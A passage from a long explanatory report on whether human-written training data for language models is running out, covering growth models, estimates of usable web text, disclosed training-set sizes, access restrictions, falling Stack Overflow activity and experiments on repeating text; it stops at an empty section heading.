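S is the stock of usable structure, in arbitrary units. Each year people add h and AI systems add c × S^p, so dS/dt = h + c × S^p. The constant c sets how productive the AI systems are, and p sets how their contribution changes as the stock grows. The equation is an illustration, since nobody has measured c or p for recorded knowledge.

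The first case is c = 0, where AI adds nothing. In this example, the stock starts at 100 units and people add 1 unit a year. Models have already learned 10 units, and they learn at a yearly rate of half the gap between them and the stock. They start by gaining 45 units a year. The rate falls to 4.6 after five years and 1.3 after ten, and eventually settles at 1, the human pace. This is the plateau the exhaustion argument predicts, and it occurs even though human knowledge grows steadily throughout.

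Now let AI systems add 1 unit a year at the start, as much as people do. The value of p decides what happens next:

| Contribution from AI | Yearly growth when S = 100 | When S = 400 | When S = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 1% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| p = 0.5 | 2% | 0.75% | 0.11% |
| p = 1 | 2% | 1.25% | 1.01% |
| p = 1.5 | 2% | 2.25% | 10% |

With p at 0.5, percentage growth fades, but the amount added each year still rises, from 2 units to 11. With p at 1, growth is exponential, settling at a constant 1 per cent. With p at 1.5, growth eventually accelerates, and the equation reaches infinity after about 167 years. No real stock could do that, so some other limit would take over first. The long delay also shows that p above 1 does not by itself mean anything dramatic will happen soon.

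A lasting return to the human pace therefore requires AI's contribution to be negligible or to shrink in absolute terms as the stock grows (p below zero). Diminishing returns alone are not enough. To assume that no other source can replace human-made structure is to assume that one of these conditions holds. The data processing inequality gives this assumption some support, because AI systems could add evidence about unrecorded events only by making observations or running experiments.

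The equation resembles one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth through new ideas. In his model, the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on the stock of existing ideas raised to a power, which corresponds to p. Jones multiplies these two influences, whereas the equation above adds them. Past discoveries can make the next one easier, by providing tools, or harder, because people find the easy ideas first. Economists have found that the power is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth takes ever more research effort. If AI can do research, it adds researchers whose number and skill grow with the technology.

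### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Jones's model to AI research. It examines whether better AI systems speed up the improvement of algorithms enough for progress to accelerate even if staff and computing power don't grow. The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

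Suppose a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by 15 per cent. On the nine economists' estimates, that eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, so they need correspondingly less computation for the same result. That gain raises the next model's score by about one point, which leads to another one-point gain in the same way. If each point raises research productivity by more than 15 per cent, progress accelerates and the acceleration sustains itself.

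Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9 per cent. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, spread over the 16 points by which Claude had improved since February 2025. At that strength, each point leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6 of a point, which leads to another of about 0.3. The gains keep shrinking, but if the strength stayed constant, the total would be about 2.3 points for every point that came from outside. So a loop well below the threshold can more than double the effect of new staff and chips.

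The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an exaggeration, in which case the loop is weaker than estimated. They also think the feedback has been getting stronger, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength. METR, which measures AI capabilities and employs two of the economists, calls the calibration "very loose" in a research note (2026) and says nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

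The calculation also leaves out data, although the fuller version of the model includes it as a possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much a shortage would matter. Some researchers think better algorithms mostly let developers get more from the same data, in which case running out would matter less over time. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, a shortage would weaken the loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers can benefit only once from better filtering of web text, while AI may help produce the data for later stages of training. Growth could also pay for more data, creating a separate feedback loop through the economy.

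A bottleneck can end an acceleration that has already begun. Suppose training has two processes that each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Total computation falls by only about half, because the other process is unchanged. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that picks apples, starting from the common complaint that such agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. If AI is best at problems whose solutions can be checked easily and automatically, it could advance quickly in software and mathematics while progress stayed slow in work that is harder to check.

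### A friction or a barrier

Genewein and colleagues list the data shortage among several things that could slow progress from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations. They consider it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that can meaningfully improve them. But they suggest that developers may be able to use computation to produce more data. A model uses extra computation to improve its answers, and its successor trains on those answers until it can match their quality without the extra computation. AlphaZero learned board games in much this way. If this works widely enough, the shortage would slow progress without stopping it, and AI's term in the equation could be large.

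Self-improvement depends on knowing which answers are better. In Go the rules determine who wins, but Genewein and colleagues call the general case unsolved and warn that self-improvement may stall or degenerate unless feedback grows equally fast. They are less worried that research will become harder. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the work, a company might run 18 times as many of them within weeks, though the experiments would still take as long as before.

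The "abstraction barrier" described by Genewein and colleagues comes closer to a true plateau. Alexander Lerchner, a contributor to their report, proposed that models trained on human concepts can recombine them but may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. If so, progress might be limited to the rate of empirical science, because somebody has to test new concepts against the physical world. Genewein and colleagues allow that large groups of AI systems might still far outperform people. The hypothesis resembles Misra's claim that models cannot make a new manifold, and has similar support. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science known before Newton, and judge it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. No human reader got there from those texts either. Physicists needed two more centuries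 of observation and mathematics, so the example does not show whether the limit lies in the model or in the texts it was trained on.

Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, accepts that high-quality human data is finite and expects growth from larger models and datasets to meet increasing friction. Kebande sees this as the end of a familiar way of scaling, but thinks progress could continue through systems that remember, plan, use tools and check their work. The paper has no equation and doesn't estimate how much each source of friction would slow growth. Its conclusion is consistent with the floor in the Chinchilla law and with most of the growth paths in the table, so it does little to help choose between those paths.

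### The comparison with oil

Kebande repeats Sutskever's comparison of data with fossil fuel. The idea of a peak comes from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, who in 1956 forecast when American oil production would start to decline. He assumed that an oil region's output rises and falls in a bell shape. In the usual mathematical version, the total extracted follows a logistic curve whose ceiling, K, is all the oil that will ever be recovered. Yearly production peaks when half of K has been extracted. Hubbert put K for the United States at 150 to 200 billion barrels and the peak between 1965 and 1970.

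American oil production did peak in 1970, and then fell for most of the next four decades. But by 2018 it had passed the old record, because companies had learned to drill horizontally and fracture shale, and high prices made this worth doing. Hubbert had also expected world production to peak around 2000, but it kept rising. K had changed even though the geology had not, because K had always been the amount companies could recover with the methods they had, at a price buyers would pay.

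The same can happen to data. A higher price can bring in unscanned archives, private records and new writing commissioned from experts. Better methods can turn recordings into text or extract more structure from text that developers already have, as in the chess experiment, which changed the order of the data. But the comparison also supports the pessimists, because developers, like oil companies, tend to use the richest and cheapest sources first. Hubbert was also right about the United States for nearly half a century, so an eventual substitute may not help anyone who needs it within five years.

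The analogy with peak oil fails after the peak. When oil production falls, there is less oil to burn, whereas training leaves text intact. If the supply of text not yet used for training dwindled, models would gain less from it each year but keep what they had already learned, and their successors could learn it again. A peak in data could therefore slow or stop progress, but it would not cause the decline that makes peak oil alarming.

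### What each outcome would look like

| Outcome | What people would observe |
|---|---|
| Loss and ability both reach a floor | Larger models trained on the same text gain less each time, including on tasks with automatic checks, and later training does not make up the difference |
| Loss flattens but ability rises | Pretraining brings little, while scores keep climbing, fastest in mathematics, software and other fields with cheap checks |
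| Models catch up, then keep the human pace | Models approach expert level in field after field and then improve only as people publish new results |
| AI adds structure with diminishing returns (p between 0 and 1) | AI produces a growing number of new and useful results, but percentage growth slows unless staff and computing power increase |
| AI's contribution feeds on itself (p of 1 or more) | Progress holds its pace or accelerates even when staff and computing power stay constant |
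| The stock expands as oil reserves did | Developers pay more for data, use sources they once ignored, and researchers raise their estimates of the usable stock |

More than one of these could happen at once, in different fields. The middle rows are also hard to tell apart while companies keep expanding. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff and computing power each roughly triple every year. Growth that fast could hide a weak feedback loop behind a steady trend, or hide the early effects of a data shortage. A period of constant computing power would be a better test, because any further progress would have to come from better methods, better data or AI's own contribution.

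## Measurements of the stock, its use and its renewal

To find out whether the stock of human-made data grows more slowly than developers' use of it, one needs to know how much usable text exists, how much of it goes into training and how much people add each year. Researchers have estimated the stock in some detail, but with wide margins of error. The evidence on use is less complete because the companies with the strongest models no longer publish the exact size of their training sets.

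### Counting public text

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper that the team revised in 2024 with new methods. The 2024 version counts text on the indexed web, the pages search engines can find.

Nobody publishes the number of indexed web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from Google's search results. They chose 100 words, some common and some rare, measured how often each appeared in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also about 250 billion, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. But Google's counts are not very reliable.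 For the same words, its interface for programmers gave counts about twice as high as its ordinary search page.

An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so a page holds roughly 1,750 tokens. Multiplying the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues used a range for each quantity instead of a single value, and estimated a median of 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

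As a check, they also estimated the stock from how much people write. Using figures from the large platforms, they estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled this by the number of users in every other year and added up the results, which gave 3,100 trillion. This total serves as an upper bound because it includes text behind logins, and it assumes that the average user has always written as much as in 2024. At the low end, they estimated that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training sets derive, contains 130 trillion tokens.

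Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged the quality of a dataset by how well a model performs when trained on a fixed amount of it. From two experiments on filtering, they concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues then raised the figure again, because a model can gain from training on a text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* had estimated that repetition could be worth at most 3 to 15 times the original data. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because anything higher would take a wasteful number of passes.

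Epoch AI's result is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion is almost exactly a fifth of 510 trillion, multiplied by three. It therefore represents roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text, which developers can use to about the same effect as three times that amount.

### The forecast for 2026 to 2032

Villalobos and colleagues projected the demand for text in two ways. The simpler projection assumes that training sets will keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, as they did across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, so four more years of growth at that rate would bring them to 332 trillion, just above the estimated stock.

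The other projection starts from computing power. Training takes about 6 operations for each parameter and each token, and Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the number of operations a developer can afford, the best amount of data is

D = √(20 × C / 6)

Epoch AI expected the largest training run to reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, which gives a D of about 408 trillion tokens. This projection grows more slowly after 2030, because chips, electricity and money limit C. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. Their median date for training sets to match the stock is 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

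Even a large error in the estimated stock would change this date little. Demand that grows by a factor of 2.4 a year increases tenfold in about 2.6 years, so a stock ten times as large would last only about 2.6 years longer. The forecast is much more sensitive to the assumption that demand will keep growing at its past rate, which developers do not have to maintain.

Developers might also use text faster by overtraining, Epoch AI's term for training a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends. A developer who expects many customers may prefer this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, a model needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much data for the same amount of computation, and the projected date for running out moves from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much data and would have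 used up the stock by 2025. Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of ten, so a factor of 100 was conceivable, but no developer has disclosed a training set close to 300 trillion tokens.

Even at that point, Epoch AI expected progress to continue for a time. It calculated that developers who kept enlarging their models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still gain as much as they would from about a hundredfold increase in computation with unlimited data. After that the gains would level off, as the Chinchilla law implies.

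### Why the 2022 forecast changed

The original version of the paper predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The forecast was right in a narrow sense, because Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

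The predicted shortage of high-quality text mattered less than expected because the definition of high quality was too strict. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, so Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of the stock by five. It multiplied the estimate by a further two to five after researchers found that models could reuse text. The estimate thus grew more than tenfold in two years, although people had not written ten times as much. More of the existing text now counted as usable, and Hubbert's ceiling for American oil moved for a similar reason.

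A stricter definition can shrink the stock again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and describes training sets as approaching that limit, though several developers' training sets had already passed that count. The difference from Epoch AI's 300 trillion comes largely from what counts as high quality and whether repeated reading counts. A claim that the data has or hasn't run out is therefore partly a claim about which text is worth training on.

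Epoch AI did not revise its own figure in any of the ten *Data Insights* it published between 16 September and 18 November 2026, though it may still do so. These cover chips, spending and the use of AI in research, among other topics.

### The largest disclosed training sets

Developers who release downloadable models often say how much data they trained them on. Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4, both from April 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two new models on 33 trillion. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models from Xiaomi, one trained on 30 trillion tokens and a smaller one on 48 trillion. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, reports 45 trillion for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026.

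| Model | Released | Tokens in pretraining | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | Text |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion | Text and images |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | Text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | Text |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 45 trillion | Text, images, audio and video |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | 30 trillion | 27 trillion in a text stage, 3 trillion in a mixed stage |
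| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 2026 | 48 trillion | 26 trillion in a text stage, 22 trillion in a mixed stage |

The totals for text have hardly grown since April 2025. If the record of 36 trillion tokens had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would have reached about 134 trillion by October 2026. The larger totals of 2026 include pictures, sound and video, and the mixed stage accounts for nearly half of the total for the smaller MiMo model.

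One explanation is that good text has become hard to find. If developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens, the archive contains 13 to 52 trillion usable ones, and the text-only totals for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 fall within that range. A developer who relies mainly on the free archive may already have used most of its distinct good text. Another explanation is that developers prefer to use additional computing power for reinforcement learning. Both could be true, and the published totals are not enough to distinguish between them. DeepSeek's corpus held a little over 32 trillion tokens and its larger model trained on 33 trillion, which suggests that the company barely repeated its data and could have repeated it more.

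These totals also include text that no person wrote. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token training mixture for which the developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. A training set can therefore grow without using more of the human stock.

The strongest models might have used far more. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but its form offers only three size ranges for text. OpenAI ticked the top one, "More than 10 trillion tokens", for GPT-6 Astra, and xAI chose the same range in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). In a blog post, Maynard counted six filings in this range, including one for SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, reports in *GPAI Training Transparency* that it could not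 find required summaries for some models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

Epoch AI's table has one much larger entry, 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. But this figure seems to come from dividing an estimate of the model's training computation by its size. An error in either number would make the token figure wrong too, so it is poor evidence that anyone has trained on half the stock.

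### Private text, video and sensor data

Villalobos and colleagues left private text out of their main count, but estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens and messaging services a similar amount. For the platforms, they divided the text on one site by that site's share of web traffic. This gave a total of 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook's figures and 140 trillion using Reddit's, so the average across these and other sites is only a rough guide.

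Adding private text would bring the raw total to about 3 quadrillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. In practice the delay would probably be shorter, because users never agreed to have their messages used for training, much of the writing is poor, and competing companies own different parts of it.

Conversations with AI systems are a newer private source. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 45 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek-V4's whole corpus. These figures exclude the human side of the conversations, in which people may explain a problem, correct a mistake or report whether the advice worked. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among its sources, along with data from partner organisations, material from human trainers and synthetic data.

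Estimates of the stock of images and video depend on how many text tokens an image is counted as. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 30 tokens for an image and the same for each second of video. YouTube users upload about 500 hours of video a minute, and the site accounts for about 7 per cent of internet traffic. The published estimate for all video is 1,350 trillion tokens, although ten years of YouTube uploads, scaled up by the site's share of traffic, would come to roughly 4,000 trillion. Either figure would make video comparable in size with the web, and if demand kept growing at its past rate, the larger figure would last little more than a year longer than the smaller one.

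The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that connected devices could contribute 10¹⁷ tokens of sensor data a year, more than 300 times Epoch AI's estimate of usable text. But a model learns much less from a thermostat token than from a token of prose. Some sensor data may be mostly noise, like the small images that Finzi and colleagues tested, while a long temperature log may be highly repetitive. The amount of sensor data is therefore a poor measure of how much structure it contains. Still, sensor data, like the DNA sequences that Evo learned from, is evidence against the broadest reading of the exhaustion argument.

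### Restrictions on access

The count of public text also assumes that developers may use whatever a search engine can find, but website owners increasingly object. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of about 14,000 web domains. A robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit.

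Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt rules restricted about 5 per cent of all tokens in C4, a widely used training set made from Common Crawl. They restricted over 28 per cent of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4, though many of these terms contradicted the same site's robots.txt file. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large part of the web, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

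Even if such restrictions removed 45 per cent of the stock, demand growing at its historical rate would exhaust the rest only about eight months sooner. The loss in quality may matter more, because the sites that restrict access are disproportionately ones that people keep up to date. A model trained only on the unrestricted sites would learn from older and less carefully edited text.

The amount of text developers have actually lost is harder to measure. A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, and a company that has already copied a page can keep training on it unless a court or a contract prevents this. Large companies can also buy access. Restrictions therefore most affect universities, small companies and others who depend on free archives.

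### How quickly people add to the stock

Villalobos and colleagues assumed, with little direct evidence, that the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear as fast as new ones arrive. Studies suggest that between 2 and 16 per cent of links stop working each year. Google may also drop less useful pages to keep its index manageable.

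*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl has over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, which would be growth of 12 to 20 per cent a year. But many of those pages are new copies of old ones. When the archive held 250 billion pages, Villalobos and colleagues counted 75 billion distinct addresses.

If the stock of about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens grew by 10 per cent a year, it would gain 10 trillion tokens annually, less than a third of what DeepSeek used in a single training run. That is slow enough to support Sutskever's argument, because developers could not have kept multiplying their training sets by 2.4 a year using only new public writing.

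### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

AI may also reduce how much people write in public. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. In a 2024 article in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs examined how posting there changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared this change with changes on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were of little help.

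Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. The comparison assumes that all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends. Some Russian and Chinese programmers did use ChatGPT, which would make the true effect larger than this estimate. Activity fell most for the most popular programming languages, as expected if people were asking ChatGPT instead. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and user ratings showed no significant change in the quality of posts, so the site lost useful contributions as well as beginners' questions.

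Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen, writing in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, also found a decline at Stack Overflow but no sign of one in comparable groups on Reddit. They suggested that social ties kept people on Reddit. A chatbot can probably replace a site where strangers exchange answers more easily than one where people enjoy talking to each other.

The effect on Wikipedia is less clear. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that visits by people had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, and blamed AI summaries in search engines and the popularity of social video. Its figures measure only reading, and lack a comparison group like the one in the Stack Overflow study. A 2024 study of twelve language editions by Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl found no fall in reading or editing after the release of ChatGPT, although page views grew more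 slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available. The Foundation worries because editors start out as readers, so a fall in visits might reduce editing only after several years.

A question that someone asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow still counts as part of the stock as defined here, since OpenAI may be able to train on the conversation. But the public and other AI developers lose access to it. The conversation also lacks an expert's answer that other experts have read and voted on, which is what made Stack Overflow so useful for training.

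### Machine-written web pages

New web pages have become a less reliable source of human writing. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a finding that 74.2 per cent of newly published pages contain AI-generated material. The figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving search rankings. It includes every page on which Ahrefs' detector found any machine-written text, so a page on which a person used a chatbot to tidy up two paragraphs would count. In Ahrefs' breakdown of about 900,000 pages from April 2025, only 2.5 per cent were entirely machine-written, and most of the others mixed human and machine text.

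Detectors make mistakes, particularly on edited text, and pages are a poor unit for measuring the stock because marketing sites publish so many of them. Satharasi and Iyengar cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of text on the active web is synthetic, but they describe that text in one place as AI-generated and in another as AI-generated or AI-edited, and the two amounts could be very different. They also report lower estimates for particular kinds of writing, with AI assisting in 18 per cent of financial complaints and 24 per cent of corporate press releases.

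One study measured how similar English Wikipedia articles were to one another in each year from 2013 to 2025. Similarity rose steadily, but it began rising well before the public had access to large language models. The researchers suggest that earlier translation software might be responsible. Changes in Wikipedia's rules or in the selection of articles could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that chatbots have made writing more uniform.

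Machine-written pages make human-written text harder to find, though they don't reduce the amount of it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company filters out mass-produced and templated web pages to lower the risk of model collapse. Older copies of the web become more valuable as machine-written pages spread, since nearly everything in an archive from 2020 came from people. Developers now have to search through more text to find each new human-written page. It takes experiments to measure how much harm the remaining machine-written text does in training.

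### Models of knowledge collapse

In the earlier growth equation, the human contribution, h, was constant. In models of knowledge collapse, h depends on AI, so a more useful system can lead people to contribute less.

Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) models a community whose members can learn by sampling from the whole range of what is known, or more cheaply from an AI system that gives them only the central, most common part. Each person weighs the lower price against the chance of finding something valuable at the edges. What people learn becomes the shared knowledge that others start from, so if most choose the AI, unusual ideas gradually disappear from it. In Peterson's standard simulation, making the AI 20 per cent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

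That number depends on his assumptions, particularly that the AI system omits rare knowledge. A chatbot that helped people find obscure papers would have the opposite effect. Peterson also found that people could largely avoid the loss if they recognised the value of rare knowledge and went looking for it.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice affects people's incentive to learn. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work to understand their own problem also add a little to the general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution. An AI system that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to do that work. Decisions improve at first, but if the advice is accurate enough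 and people respond strongly enough, contributions shrink until the general knowledge disappears.

The Stack Overflow results fit the first part of this story, since people posted less once they had a good substitute. No study has yet shown the rest. A fall in h would slow the growth of the stock without shrinking it, unless old knowledge also lost its value, as a programming guide does when the language changes. In the earlier example of a 100-unit stock, halving h would lower yearly growth from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The outcome also depends on AI adding nothing general of its own. If a coding agent solved a new bug and published the solution, the community would gain what the programmer no longer posted.

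### Paid experts and training environments

While free contributions to some sites have fallen, developers have begun to pay for new material. They hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and mathematicians to write difficult problems with worked solutions, to judge models' answers and to help build training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program or a software project with a known fault. It contains tasks for the model to attempt and a verifier or other method of grading the result.

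AI companies rarely publish what they spend on human-made training data, so the best figures come from suppliers and the press. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than 1 billion dollars in revenue in 2024. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying those experts over 1.5 million dollars a day. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than 1 billion dollars on training environments over the following year. The Anthropic figure is for possible spending, mostly in 2026, and the amounts overlap because a developer's spending is a supplier's revenue.

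Such sums buy very little text. If Mercor's experts earn 100 dollars an hour and produce 1,000 usable tokens an hour, 1.5 million dollars a day would buy about 5.5 billion tokens a year, roughly one six-thousandth of DeepSeek-V4's training data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would need a year to write 70 trillion words, and that their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. They concluded that developers could not economically replace the web this way.

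Counting tokens understates the value of this work because developers do not use it like web text. In each step of the reinforcement learning that *MiMo-V2.6* describes, the model attempts 1,568 tasks 16 times each. Each attempt is 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, so one task leads to about 2 million tokens per step. If the task and its tests took 2,000 tokens to write, the model would generate about a thousand times as much text. The model's own attempts add nothing to the human stock, but the expert's work provides a way to tell which of them succeeded.

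Bennett's account of value also applies here. A difficult problem with a reliable test may take an expert several days to write, and the length of the file doesn't reflect most of that work. An expert can also write about the things that current models get wrong, whereas another thousand web pages would mostly repeat what the models have already learned. A few billion tokens of this kind could matter more than a trillion ordinary ones, although nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many ordinary tokens one expert token is worth.

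The supply of paid work can grow with revenue, unlike the supply of volunteers' writing. But paid work covers only the subjects that a developer chooses to pay for, and the results usually stay private. Every later developer could use an answer that a programmer posted on Stack Overflow in 2015, but an AI company's competitors may have to pay someone else to recreate the tests that programmers write for it today.

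## Experiments on repeating, rewriting and generating text

Developers who cannot find much more human writing can train on what they have several times, have a model rewrite it, or train on text that a model has generated. Researchers study these options by giving small models a fixed amount of human text and measuring how far the loss falls. They often express a gain as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much human text an ordinary method would need to reach the same loss.

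### The value of a second pass

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on samples of the web collection C4. In one set of experiments, models of equal size trained on the same total number of tokens, but some repeated a smaller amount of text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. The researchers found no significant difference in performance on 19 language tasks for up to about four passes.

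Their formula assumes that each further pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R* sets how slowly repeated text loses its value, and the researchers' best estimate for it was 15.4.

| Passes | Value in fresh text, as a multiple of the distinct tokens |
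|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

D′ can't exceed 1 + R*, or about 16.4, times the number of distinct tokens, however often they are repeated. In the scaling law that goes with this formula, the penalty for limited data is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.35th power of D′, so endless repetition would reduce the penalty by a factor of only about 2.7.

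The ceiling is uncertain. The formula also discounts parameters beyond what a model's data can support. When Muennighoff and colleagues discounted only the repeated data, R* came out at 2.9, which implies a ceiling of 3.9, and the fit was only slightly worse. These two versions roughly match the range of 3 to 15 that Epoch AI started from in its estimate of the stock.

The researchers also found that they could replace up to half of the prose with Python code without lowering scores on the language tasks. Scores on two of those tasks improved as soon as they added any code. Using code makes a limited supply of prose last longer, but it still relies on human-made data, because people write programs too.

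### When repetition does harm

The formula assumes that extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was a simplification, and they left out most of the runs in which the loss rose again. Such a rise is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training text at the expense of patterns that also appear in other text. On the first pass over a forum post, a model learns a little about how people write on forums. By the fortieth, it may be able to reproduce the post, including its spelling mistakes, and the adjustments that made this possible can make it worse at predicting other posts.

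Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, deal with this by counting repeated tokens as fresh ones and then adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest version,

penalty = P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the experiments. The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large or has half as much distinct text. To test the advice this gives, they took 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation, and trained the model that each formula recommended. The Chinchilla law, which ignores repetition, chose 700 million parameters and ten passes, and Muennighoff's formula chose 950 million and seven. The new law chose 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes, and that model had the lowest loss of the three.

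Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without relying on a fitted formula. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, so they could look up how much fresh text gave the same loss as a repeated run. A token on the second pass was worth between 87 and 102 per cent of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

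2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of tokens processed, repeats included. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Llama 3 70B had about 214 tokens per parameter, which would put the halfway point near ten passes, but the largest model behind the rule had 361 million parameters. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a direct comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Muennighoff's formula cannot produce that result.

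With a fixed amount of distinct text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for developers who hope to train ever larger models on the same text. Chai and Xiong also got a much higher loss, at the same overall counts, when they repeated one part of the text several times before moving on to the next. Danny Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that repeating 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times noticeably damaged a model.

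These limits depend partly on the training method, which Chai and Xiong did not vary. Lovelace and colleagues used stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks parameters towards zero unless training on the data counteracts it, and this cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

### Better use of the same text

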